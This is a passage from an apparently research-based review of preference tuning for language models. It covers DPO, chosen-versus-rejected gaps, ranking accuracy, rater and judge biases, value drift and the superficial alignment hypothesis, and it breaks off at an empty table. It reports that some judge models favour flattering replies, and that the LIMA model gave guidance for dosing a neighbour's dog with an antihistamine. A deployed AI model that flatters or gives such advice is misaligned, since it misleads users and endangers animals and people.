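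How often each pair of responses is compared can matter as much as which response is preferred. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) uses a toy model with three responses, worth 2, 1 and 0. The model has a single adjustable number, so making the middling response more likely always makes the best one less likely. When 50 of 60 comparisons were between the middling response and the worst, DPO gave the best response a probability of 21 percent, the lowest of the three. With ten comparisons of each kind, the best response got 48 percent. Real models have billions of adjustable numbers and far more freedom, but the example shows that two datasets that reflect identical values can push a model in opposite directions.

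### The gap between the responses, or the quality of the better one?

If preference training depends on the difference between two responses, a pair of mediocre responses should be useful as long as one is better. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. DPO training used pairs in which the chosen response had three headings and the rejected one had two. This raised the average to 81, with nearly every word turned into a heading. SFT on the three-heading responses instead reduced the average to 4.4. DPO with the chosen and rejected responses swapped reduced it to 1.1, and DPO on pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged at 6.1. No response in the three-versus-two pairs had more than three headings, so DPO had learned to increase the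 number of headings and did so far beyond the examples.

Geng and colleagues then applied the idea to a full-scale recipe, starting from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an SFT model built on Llama 3.1. The model's makers had tuned it on responses from strong models, with GPT-4o as the judge. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but took every chosen response from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and every rejected one from the 1.5-billion-parameter version. The average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original preference data, so very different responses produced about equally good models.

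To see how large the gap has to be, Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from pairs of Qwen models of different sizes and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Results improved until the average rating gap reached about 0.55, after which nearly all the datasets performed about the same. But preferring the 72-billion-parameter model's responses to those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made the tuned model worse than it was before training. They suspect this happened because training suppressed rejected responses that were much better than anything the tuned model could write.

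In August 2025, Pan and colleagues concluded instead that the quality of the chosen responses matters most. They used the same SFT model, ranked several responses to each UltraFeedback prompt by a reward model's score, and averaged their results over three seeds. When the rejected response was always the worst one, improving the chosen response from "low" to "best" raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 25.8 to 36.5 percent. When the chosen response was always the best one, changing the rejected response only moved the win rate between 33.6 and 36.5 percent. In a further test, better chosen responses with a similar gap between chosen and rejected added 7.1 to 8.7 points, while a wider gap with identical chosen responses added 0.8 to 1.4.

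The two sets of results conflict less than the conclusions do. Geng and colleagues also found that widening the gap stops helping beyond a certain point, and Pan and colleagues' "small" gaps may already have been past it. Both agree that very weak chosen responses limit a model. They disagree mainly over whether a model can surpass its chosen responses. Pan and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect a tuned model to write much better responses than the chosen ones. Yet Geng and colleagues' model scored 36.1 on AlpacaEval 2, about twice the 17.8 of the small Qwen model that wrote its chosen responses. The quality of chosen responses seems to strongly influence chat benchmark scores without setting a firm limit on them.

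Either account helps explain why popular datasets have similar effects. Their makers usually ensure a clear gap in quality and take the chosen responses from capable models, so most datasets meet both conditions. However, these experiments measured benchmark scores, not stance.

### Tuned models still rank many pairs wrongly

One measure of how far training moves a model is ranking accuracy, the share of pairs for which the model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, found that many tuned models of the time, including Llama 2 Chat and Gemma, scored below 60 percent on common preference datasets, where guessing would score 50. On one validation set, four tuned models ranked only 40 to 42 percent of pairs correctly. These low scores are partly due to length,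 since a longer response has a lower total probability and chosen responses are usually longer. After a correction for length, the same four models scored 53 to 54 percent.

Chen and colleagues also calculated how well these models would do if training had reached the exact optimum. Without the length correction, the median estimates ranged from 93 to 99 percent. The models were therefore far from that optimum, which fits the idea that short training keeps them alike.

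In one paper, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO on HH-RLHF had corrected fewer than 10 percent of the pairs it originally ranked wrongly when it reached its lowest validation loss. A theorem in the same paper explains why. If the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability higher by c, the ranking flips only once the loss on that pair falls to −log σ(βc). With c at 50 and β at 0.1, the loss has to fall from its initial 0.69 to 0.007. A c of 50 isn't extreme for responses hundreds of tokens long, because small differences per token add up.

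Newer measurements are similar. Yuan and colleagues report a ranking accuracy of 55.9 percent for their Llama 3 model after DPO and 60.4 percent after HyPO. Even a reference model that had already been preference-tuned misranked about 45 percent of the UltraFeedback training pairs. *AgenticGen* (2026), a paper on a system for making video advertisements, reports a rise from 50.2 to 57.4 percent after DPO, but the post-tuning figure is based on implicit rewards instead of raw probabilities, so it isn't directly comparable. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) explains that DPO compares probability ratios relative to the reference model, so a pair can count as learned while the raw ranking is still wrong.

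Tuning can succeed even when ranking accuracy is low. A model can learn the general difference between the two responses in a pair without changing which one it assigns the higher probability, and it will almost never write either one word for word. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the tuned model's answers beat the reference model's about 65 percent of the time, while its ranking accuracy stayed around 60 percent. When training moved the model further from the reference, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell.

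### When preferences are nearly certain

So far, small differences between datasets have made small differences to short training runs. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) shows that this does not always hold. Under Bradley–Terry and a wide class of similar models, it proves, the predicted probability of one preference can be arbitrarily sensitive to the probability of another when that second probability is close to 0 or 100 percent.

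Suppose a dataset compares dogs with cats and cats with birds, but never dogs with birds. Cats beat birds only 2 percent of the time. If a model learns that dogs beat cats 99.99 percent of the time, Bradley–Terry implies that dogs beat birds 99.5 percent of the time (the paper prints 0.96, but its formula gives 0.995). If it learns 98.01 percent instead, dogs beat birds about 50 percent of the time. The two models would agree almost perfectly on the pairs in the dataset but differ widely on the missing pair. This happens because small differences in probability near 100 percent correspond to large differences in reward. A probability of 99.99 percent corresponds to a reward difference of 9.2, and 98.01 percent to 3.9.

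Xu and Kankanhalli looked for the same effect in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They wrote synthetic pairs about the three animals, fixed one preference at 99 percent, and varied a second in steps of five percentage points. They then trained the model with DPO on each version of the data, using three seeds. The preference between the two animals that the data never compared sometimes swung from near 0 to near 100 percent after a fairly small change in the data. Some swings occurred outside the range the theorem predicts, which the researchers suggest may be due to the model's existing biases or difficulties in optimisation.

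The effect requires two lopsided preferences that pull in opposite directions. Raters who split 55–45 over a car ban are not nearly lopsided enough, and near that split, small changes in preferences change the formula's output only slightly. Labels that follow a rule with hardly any exceptions can be more than lopsided enough.

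## What do preference pairs reward, style or substance?

Preference tuning teaches a model whatever consistently separates the chosen responses from the rejected ones. Two datasets can cover different topics and come from different raters, yet have nearly the same effect if the chosen responses in both tend to be, for example, better organised. Spotting this similarity requires examining the pairs themselves, not just the datasets' names and sources, and there are usually too many pairs to read.

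### How to find out what raters reward

Researchers usually guess a feature, such as length or politeness, and count how often raters favour it. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that doesn't require guessing features first.

The method starts with an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers that reflects its meaning. Subtracting one response's numbers from the other's gives a list that captures how the two differ, but people can't interpret it directly. A sparse autoencoder, which is a small neural network, makes the differences readable by learning to rebuild each list from about four of 32 available features. With so few features per pair, each one has to stand for a kind of difference that recurs across the dataset.

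A language model then compares five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and proposes a description, such as "uses emojis". A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the team keeps the feature only if these judgements correlate with the feature's strength. On average, about 20 of the 32 features in a dataset pass this test.

The last step relates the features to the raters' choices. For each feature, the team fits

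P(A beats B) = σ(a + b · feature difference + c · length difference)

where σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model. The length term matters because structured answers also tend to be longer. Without it, headings would get credit for a preference that was really about length. The team then calculates how much each feature changes the predicted win rate.

The features capture much but not all of what raters reward. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, they averaged 0.67 across the datasets, compared with 0.77 for a reward model trained for the task. They did nearly as well as the reward model on Chatbot Arena (0.70 against 0.72) and much worse on HH-RLHF (0.59 against 0.79). Movva and colleagues removed questions with a single right answer, such as maths problems, so their results cover preferences on open-ended questions and provide little evidence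 of how much raters reward correctness.

### Shared tastes and real disagreements

The team analysed seven datasets: Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF, PRISM, Reddit upvotes, the preference mixture behind the Tülu 3 models, PKU-SafeRLHF (a safety dataset), and Community Alignment (a newer dataset with raters in five countries). The table shows some of the larger effects, in percentage-point changes in predicted win rate after correcting for length.

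| Dataset | Raises the win rate | Lowers the win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold text (+19) | Refusing a request (−31) |
| Community Alignment | Direct, practical suggestions (+36) | Prose instead of lists (−48) |
| HH-RLHF | Advice instead of clarifying questions (+7) | Going along with violent or illegal requests (−14) |
| PRISM | An informative answer instead of a refusal or brief acknowledgement (+44) | Declining to give a view on controversial topics (−14) |
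| Reddit | Concise, direct advice (+31) | A brief reply with no substance (−12) |
| Tülu 3 mixture | A coherent, structured set of instructions (+27) | A short, minimal reply (−34) |

Raters across the datasets tend to like direct, on-topic answers and to prefer structured formatting to paragraphs of prose. Tuning a model on almost any of these datasets would therefore push it towards direct, well-organised answers. This fits the finding that most of Ivison and colleagues' 14 datasets improved instruction following.

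Most of the other preferences are specific to one dataset, and some conflict. To allow a direct comparison, a language model checked 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets for the same dozen features. Flippant jokes raise the predicted win rate in Reddit and Chatbot Arena but lower it in HH-RLHF. Chatbot Arena's voters like an informal tone, which PRISM's raters disliked most. Reddit users favour critical answers that stress harms, while Community Alignment's raters disfavour them. Developers often mix several datasets, which may partly cancel out these opposing preferences and leave mainly the shared ones.

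The datasets conflict most sharply over safety. HH-RLHF's raters reward responses that deflect unethical requests, whereas the strongest effect in the Chatbot Arena data is voters' dislike of refusals. This helps explain why Ivison and colleagues' models became so much less safe after training on Arena votes. It is only part of the explanation, because voters also favoured responses with sexual content, even when Movva and colleagues removed every pair that contained a refusal.

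Changing a fairly small number of pairs had a large effect. A reward model trained on the Arena votes scored 8.9 percent on a safety test where guessing would score 25 percent. The team then swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the altered data scored 46.2 percent, with no clear loss on the benchmark's other tests.

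A preference can also appear to reflect raters' values when it doesn't. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowers a response's win rate by 34 points, although three-quarters of the raters place themselves in the political centre or on the left. The pairs suggest that sustainability was often irrelevant to the request. For example, one user asked for outfits for a formal event, and the rejected response advised renting or buying second-hand to protect the environment. A reward model trained on such pairs could learn to penalise the topic even where it is relevant.

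### Length, headings and flattery

Movva and colleagues found correlations, and an unmeasured difference could explain some of them. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues rewrote responses to change one feature at a time while keeping the rest as constant as possible. They made 100 pairs for each of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Three people, three general-purpose language models and four reward models trained on Skywork-Reward judged each pair.

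The models chose the response with more of the feature in over 60 percent of cases and disagreed with the human majority in 39 percent. The reward models did worst on jargon and vagueness, where they disagreed with people more than half the time. They were much closer to people on lists, which both groups favored. The general-purpose models picked the more flattering reply about 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people and roughly the same for the reward models.

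Bharadwaj and colleagues traced part of this to the training data. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork-Reward pairs, when only one response used a list, that response was chosen 65.5 percent of the time. For jargon, the figure was only 54.4 percent. The five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices, so the models seem to have exaggerated slight patterns in the data. They call the labels in this dataset human preferences, but another reward model made most of the choices in Skywork-Reward, so some of the skew may have come from that model.

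*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five language models on pairs with the same content, one formatted in Markdown (headings, lists and bold text) and the other in plain prose. Other pairs compared a response with a padded version nearly three times as long. The scores below are the share of choices for the first option minus the share for the second, so an unbiased judge would score 0.

| Judge | Markdown over plain prose | Longer over shorter |
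|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

More of the judges favored formatting than favored length. All five chose the longer response at least 88 percent of the time when it was complete and the shorter one had been cut off, so none of them simply penalized length.

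It's less clear whether people favour formatting as strongly as the models do. Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs, and they chose Markdown 57 percent of the time, while four of the five models chose it 73 to 97 percent of the time. That sample is tiny, and the result conflicts with the much larger set of votes that Movva and colleagues analysed. In their data, an estimated 18 percent of Community Alignment's raters prefer paragraphs to lists, and this preference varied more from rater to rater than any other in that dataset. Most people probably do favour structured answers, but model judges tend to favour them more uniformly.

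### What tuning changes inside a model

Biased labels don't prove that a tuned model learns mostly style, because the same pairs may also differ in honesty or accuracy. To see what a model learns, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) examined its internal activity in *The Anatomy of Alignment*. They froze two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and trained only a small adapter that strengthens or weakens sparse features at one layer. The features came from sparse autoencoders, as in Movva and colleagues' method, but here they describe what is active inside the model as it processes text.

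The team trained the adapter on UltraFeedback with SimPO, a method related to DPO that uses no reference model. SimPO trains the model to give the chosen response a higher average log-probability per token than the rejected one, by a set margin.

A language model then sorted the features into groups by their descriptions. "Style" covered features such as lists, punctuation and Markdown, and "alignment" covered ethics, safety and honesty. To find out which of the adapter's changes mattered, the team switched them off one group at a time and measured the preference loss, where lower is better.

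| Setting | Loss, 2-billion model | Loss, 9-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| Full adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Without changes to alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Without changes to style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |

Per feature, the style changes contributed about 37 times as much as the alignment changes in the smaller model and about six times as much in the larger one. The adapter also increased the share of active features related to style and roughly halved the share related to alignment.

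However, the adapter badly damaged both models. The larger one's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 34.7 to 0.2 percent, and its score on school maths problems fell from 76 percent to zero. The same model kept its maths score after ordinary SimPO tuning, so the adapter is a poor stand-in for normal preference tuning. The experiment shows that a model can go a long way towards fitting UltraFeedback's labels by changing style, but not that fully tuned models rely on style as much. The difference between the two sizes also suggests that the imbalance might shrink further in bigger models.

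### When the graders have the same tastes

Style can also distort tests of whether tuning worked. Suppose a developer tunes a model on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored the responses, and then tests it on AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT-4 model picks the winner. If GPT-4 rates responses with headings more highly, the model learns to use more headings and its win rate rises, even if the content is no better. Two models tuned on different datasets may both improve in this way and appear to have gained the same general ability.

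The problem extends beyond chat benchmarks. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) presents judges with research ideas in different writing styles and finds that the style sways language models' assessments. Human graders' tastes can also affect rankings. Movva and colleagues recalculated Chatbot Arena's ranking after swapping the labels on the 1,000 pairs with the strongest anti-refusal signal. Of 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 Elo points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

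A length control corrects for one such taste, using a regression like the one Movva and colleagues use. It estimates how much extra length raises the chance of winning, then predicts the result for answers of equal length. Suppose a tuned model wins 65 percent of its comparisons, which is 0.62 in log-odds. If the regression attributes 0.4 of that to longer answers, 0.22 remains, and the corrected win rate is about 55 percent. The regression can separate length from other qualities because the difference in length varies across prompts. AlpacaEval 2 corrects its win rates for length this way. Style control adds terms for other features, such as the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. Chatbot Arena's operators introduced a style-controlled ranking in 2024.

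Correcting for length may remove part of a real improvement, since some answers are longer because they contain more useful information. Corrections also cover only the features someone has thought to measure, so a model that flatters the judge without writing longer answers keeps its advantage. Corrected scores are still more informative than raw ones, but any remaining advantage may still come from style.

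Another option is to fix the reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the rejected response was a rewritten version with more of the unwanted feature. This reduced the reward models' disagreement with people from 39.4 to 32.5 percent and barely changed their overall benchmark scores. Disagreement rose slightly for lists and flattery, where the models had not been overly biased before.

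### A few models write the answers

Raters can only choose among the responses they are shown. In most preference datasets, language models write those responses, which may resemble each other more than the raters' opinions do. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) call this sameness an "algorithmic monoculture" in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*.

In one study, 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose among four responses to everyday prompts, including pairs of responses that leaned towards opposite values. One scale ran from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from "survival" (economic and physical security) to "self-expression" (individual autonomy). Preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their average scores were on the secular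 and self-expressive side, which contained only 41 percent of people's scores.

Sampling several answers from the same model didn't add much variety. A set of four included at least one traditional response only 15 percent of the time, and at least one survival-oriented response 30 percent of the time. A religious user who mentions a bereavement, for instance, might like a reply that draws on their faith, but if all the candidate replies are secular, that preference never enters the dataset.

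Zhang and colleagues tested how this affects tuning. They took the prompts from PRISM and had a GPT-4o judge always choose the response closer to a target value, such as traditional values. They tuned two Llama models on these choices with several methods, including SFT and DPO. When the responses came from one Llama model, or from the 21 models in the original PRISM data, the tuned models expressed the target value more strongly than the original model about as often as chance would predict. Asking a single model to write four responses that "represent diverse values" raised the win rates against the original model to around 70 to 90 percent.

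The same judge chose the responses and graded the tuned models, which may inflate the second set of win rates. But it did both in every condition, so this bias can't easily explain the contrast between them. Although the judge applied the same value throughout, unlike human raters who disagree, its choices had little effect when the responses were too alike. Similar responses may therefore be one reason Ali and colleagues found such small differences between models tuned on different groups' ratings.

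Community Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues built on this principle, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. Its annotators and PRISM's received the same instruction to discuss values with a model. Movva and colleagues found that the paired responses in PRISM still differ mostly in tone, style and whether the model engages with the question, while those in Community Alignment differ more in content. This suggests that how a team generates responses can matter as much as whom it recruits to judge them.

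Many datasets also have overlapping origins. A few model families generate and judge much of the data, and some datasets, such as Skywork-Reward, reuse pairs from others, so two datasets with different names may not be independent.

### Does ordinary preference tuning change a model's stances?

If the two responses in a pair rarely differ in values, preference tuning should leave a model's stances mostly unchanged. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested this by tracking models' stances through SFT and preference tuning.

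They took 550 questions from PRISM, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. At each checkpoint, the model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral, and they averaged these probabilities by topic. A shift of 0.10 in support therefore means roughly ten more supportive answers per hundred. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92 percent.

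They first ran SFT on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models, using one of two datasets. WildChat consists of real conversations between users and OpenAI's chatbots, while an older OpenAI model generated Alpaca's instructions and answers. On immigration, WildChat raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's share of neutral responses by 0.38, most of it within the first tenth of training. Alpaca raised the share of supportive responses by 0.15 and hardly changed the neutral share. Each shift matches the dataset behind it, as about 72 percent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67 percent of Alpaca's were supportive. Refusals counted as neutral, and they made up 62 percent of a sample of WildChat's neutral examples.

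The team then used PPO, DPO and SimPO to tune the SFT models on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, with about 61,000 pairs from each. They conclude that preference tuning caused "minimal to no" drift. The next table shows how much each stance's share shifted after tuning on UltraFeedback.

| Topic and stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion: support | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Abortion: neutral | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
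| Abortion: oppose | +0.01 | +0.06 | 0.00 |
| Immigration: support | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Immigration: neutral | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Immigration: oppose | 0.00 | +0.10 | −0.01 |
| Climate action: support | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |
| Climate action: neutral | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |
| Climate action: oppose | −0.01 | +0.10 | −0.03 |

Preference tuning usually moved stances less than the strongest SFT did, but not all of its effects were "minimal." That word fits PPO's effect on abortion, but SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27, or about 27 more supportive answers in every hundred. On immigration, SimPO's shift of 0.18 was larger than the 0.15 from SFT on Alpaca, though less than half of the 0.38 from SFT on WildChat. Some of the smaller shifts may be noise, since Bhatia and colleagues report no repeated runs with different seeds.

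Neutrality fell in all nine cases, whichever method the team used. Raters' preference for direct answers over evasive ones could explain this, especially if the SFT model had learned from WildChat to refuse. If so, a preference unrelated to climate policy would still change how often the model supports it.

### Widening the value gap

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the limited drift to a small value gap between chosen and rejected responses. They estimated that the two responses took nearly the same stance in most UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF pairs. The responses differed more in wording, tone and length. This fits the training objective, in which features shared by both responses largely cancel out.

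To test this, they built a dataset with a large gap. They collected 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF and had a Qwen model write two answers to each, one supporting the relevant position and one opposing it. In one version, the supporting answer was always the chosen one, and in the other, the opposing answer was. The next table gives the average shift towards the chosen stance across the 11 topics, calculated from their results for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model after SFT on WildChat.

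| Method | Supportive answers chosen | Opposing answers chosen |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | +0.05 |
| DPO | +0.42 | +0.49 |
| SimPO | +0.17 | +0.01 |

On abortion, DPO raised support by 0.84 with one version of the dataset and opposition by 0.90 with the other. On immigration, the supportive version raised support by 0.53, whereas DPO on UltraFeedback had raised it by only 0.02 with more than six times as many pairs. So fewer than 10,000 pairs can change a model's stances, and size alone can't explain why models tuned on small datasets are similar.

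Bhatia and colleagues argue that DPO amplifies stances the SFT model already leans towards and only partly shifts the model towards other stances. Their immigration results fit this description, but the averages don't, because they show the model moving at least as far towards opposition as towards support.

The ranking of the three methods is less certain than it looks. The team used each method's recommended settings, which gave DPO a learning rate 20 times as high as PPO's and SimPO's. The learning rate sets the size of each update, so it might partly explain why DPO moved the model furthest. In the results for models that started from SFT on Alpaca, PPO moved stances further towards opposition than DPO did, by an average of 0.36 compared with 0.27. But for those results, the paper prints identical shifts for a Llama model and a Qwen model, on every topic and with every method. At least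 one set is presumably a copying error, so it's unclear which model the numbers belong to.

Bhatia and colleagues also describe β in DPO incorrectly. They write that a smaller β holds the tuned model closer to the reference model, but in the standard derivation it allows more movement. The reward formula in their own paper implies the same, and they describe the effect correctly for PPO. They report that experiments with several values of β confirmed their statement. A short run might produce such a result, because β also multiplies DPO's gradient and a smaller value can slow learning. But a smaller β still constrains the model less, so a developer who lowered it to preserve a model's stances could get the opposite result with longer training.

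The experiment changed the topics and the consistency of the labels as well as the value gap. Every synthetic pair concerned a contested topic, whereas few UltraFeedback pairs do, and the labels always favoured the same side. If the labels had favoured the supportive answer in half of the pairs on each topic and the opposing answer in the rest, the gap within each pair would have been just as wide, but their effects on the model would mostly have cancelled out. Bhatia and colleagues didn't vary these three factors separately, so it's unclear how much each contributed to the large shifts.

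## Does tuning teach anything the base model lacked?

Bhatia and colleagues could make a model mostly support or mostly oppose abortion with fewer than 10,000 preference pairs. The model had almost certainly seen both sets of arguments in pretraining, so the pairs only had to make one set more likely. If most tuning works like this, different datasets may produce similar models because they all select from behaviours the base model already has. The superficial alignment hypothesis is a general version of this idea.

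### LIMA's thousand examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the hypothesis in *LIMA*. They proposed that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment, their word for all later tuning, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". That is, tuning selects one of the many ways a base model might continue a question. If tuning mainly teaches style, they reasoned, "a rather small set of examples" should be enough.

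To test the corollary, the team trained LIMA, a version of Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, on exactly 1,000 prompts with responses, or about 750,000 tokens. They took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, the how-to site wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and adapted 50 from a collection of language tasks. The prompts cover many subjects, but the team wanted all the responses to sound like the same helpful assistant. For example, they left out Stack Exchange answers that used the first person or were shorter than 1,200 characters. The team used only SFT, with no preference pairs.

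Crowdworkers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of five other models. For each prompt, they picked the better answer or marked neither as significantly better.

| Other model | LIMA better | Neither | Other model better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (same base model, 52,000 examples) | 53% | 21% | 26% |
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI) | 44% | 21% | 35% |
| Bard (Google) | 33% | 25% | 42% |
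| Claude (Anthropic) | 24% | 22% | 54% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 18% | 25% | 57% |

The Alpaca result fits the corollary best, because LIMA beat Alpaca twice as often as it lost, even though Alpaca was trained on 52 times as many examples. Smaller experiments also support the corollary. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not raise ChatGPT's ratings of its answers. Filtering the examples for quality, without adding any, raised the ratings by half a point on a six-point scale. Adding 30 conversations to LIMA's training data raised the share of excellent replies in longer chats from 45 to 76 percent. Thirty conversations seem far too few to teach a model how to hold one, so it had probably already learned how during pretraining.

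A forum post, *MetaAI: less is less for alignment*, argues that this evidence is thin. Zhou and colleagues emphasise that LIMA's answers were at least as good as GPT-4's in 43 percent of cases, but more than half of those were ties. The post estimates that raters who had to choose would have picked LIMA's answer 29 percent of the time. (Dropping the ties gives 24 percent.) The post also points out that the team ran no standard benchmarks, chose most of the safety prompts themselves and tested no other model on them. Even on these prompts, LIMA responded safely to only six of the ten with malicious intent. When a user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, LIMA suggested an antihistamine and gave guidelines for using it.

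Some respondents defend the human comparison because benchmark questions can leak into training data, and note that GPT-4 was the best model available. The complaint that the terms are vague is harder to answer. Zhou and colleagues never specify how good a model must be to count as "sufficiently" tuned, so almost any result could fit the corollary. The hypothesis is also mainly a claim about where a model's knowledge came from, and comparing chatbots can't show that.

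### Comparing models one token at a time

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence. They had a tuned model answer a question, always choosing the most probable token. At each position in the answer, they gave the base model the question plus the answer up to that point, and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's next token. They called a position "unshifted" if the base model ranked that token first, "marginal" if it ranked it second or third, and "shifted" if it ranked it lower.

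When the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat answered 1,000 questions, 77.7 percent of positions were unshifted and 14.5 percent were marginal. Two other pairs of base and tuned models gave similar results. The shifted tokens were mostly words such as "Thank", "However", "Here", "cannot" and "Remember", which open an answer, introduce a list, signal a refusal or add a reminder. In an answer about Chihuahuas, the breed's name, weight and length were in unshifted positions. The base and tuned models also differed less as an answer went on. Lin and colleagues conclude that tuning mainly teaches the language style of an assistant, while the knowledge comes from the base model.

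The method is good at showing that the base model has the relevant facts, but it makes the two models look more alike than they are, because the base model is always continuing the tuned model's words. If the tuned model's answer about the car ban starts with "No", the base model will probably continue with arguments against the ban, because most texts that start this way do. Nearly every later token could then be unshifted, even if the base model would have started with "Yes" and argued the opposite. Small differences also add up. If two models agreed on each token 77.7 percent of the time, independently of the other tokens, they would agree on 20 tokens in a row less than one percent of the time.

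*Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) measured how much a few tokens matter by swapping them between a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model and versions of it trained by reinforcement learning to solve maths problems, with a reward for each correct answer. In one of these versions, next-token probabilities had hardly changed at more than 98 percent of positions. The team let the base model write solutions to problems from AIME, a difficult maths competition, but had the trained model choose the token wherever the two models' probabilities differed strongly. This changed fewer than 4 percent of the tokens, or about 38 per solution, and raised the share of correct answers from 8 to 25 percent, matching the trained model. When the trained model wrote the solutions instead, about 29 tokens from the base model were enough to lower its share to 8 percent.

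The swapped tokens often looked interchangeable to a human reader. At more than 90 percent of the positions where the models differed most, the trained model's top token was among the base model's top three. Training had therefore mostly promoted tokens that the base model already ranked highly, which fits the hypothesis, but it still tripled the score. The exact percentages may not carry over to other kinds of tuning. SFT on the same base model changed the probabilities at far more positions, and *Sparse but Critical* did not test preference tuning.

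### Can a prompt do the same job?

If tuning only selects existing behaviour, a good prompt might select it too. Lin and colleagues wrote a prompt called URIAL, containing general instructions and three example questions answered in the style of a polite, well-organised assistant. In their tests, base models with this prompt matched or beat two official tuned models, Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 2 70B Chat.

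This result doesn't hold for most other models. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) compared more prompted base models with their official tuned versions on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations. The base models did fairly well on the first turn, but only the two from Lin and colleagues' study matched their tuned versions. On the second turn, prompted models did much worse than tuned ones, perhaps because the prompt contains no example of a longer conversation.

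In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) asked whether a prompted base model can reproduce what a tuned model writes. They used two sets of open-ended questions: 50 from LIMA's data, such as how to improve one's time management, and 434 yes-or-no questions on disputed topics. To compare two answers, they divided the number of word stems that appear in both by the number that appear in either. The score ranges from 0, when the answers share no stems, to 1, when they share all of them.

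Without extra prompting, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model gave more varied answers than the chat model. Its answers to the same LIMA question had an average similarity of 0.11, compared with 0.34 for the chat model's. The chat model's answers were more alike partly because each one included more information. On disputed topics, the base model usually answered yes or no, while the chat model usually presented both sides. When a base model's answer contained something the chat model had left out, GPT-4 tended to rate the base model's answer as unhelpful. Lake and colleagues conclude that tuning discards little useful information and combines into one answer what the base model would spread over several.

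They then tried to make the base model imitate the chat model by using prompts that gave it more and more help. The best prompt included the chat model's answers to similar questions and a short summary of its answer to the current question. Out of five attempts by the base model, the team kept the one closest to the chat model's answer. The average similarity was 0.33 on the LIMA questions, almost the same as the chat model's similarity to itself (0.34). On the disputed topics, the two figures were 0.31 and 0.36.

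This shows that the base model can write such answers, but the test was generous. The summary revealed much of the content, including which side the chat model took, if any. The team also compared the best of five attempts with an average. And the measure is poor at detecting a change of stance because it ignores common words, which in the software they used include "not". An answer that recommends a car ban and one that rejects it could get a perfect score if they otherwise used the same words.

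### How much can the last layer carry?

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the superficial part of tuning in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. A language model processes text in many layers, and the last layer converts the result into a score for every possible next token. The team froze everything in a Llama 2 base model except this last layer, which they trained to reproduce the chat model's token probabilities. The retrained layer can favour some words over others, but it can't change how the earlier layers combine information, so the team counts whatever it learns as superficial. For comparison, they also tuned the base models on LIMA's 1,000 examples.

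| Model | School maths | Truthful and informative answers | Toxicity (lower is better) | Harm (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
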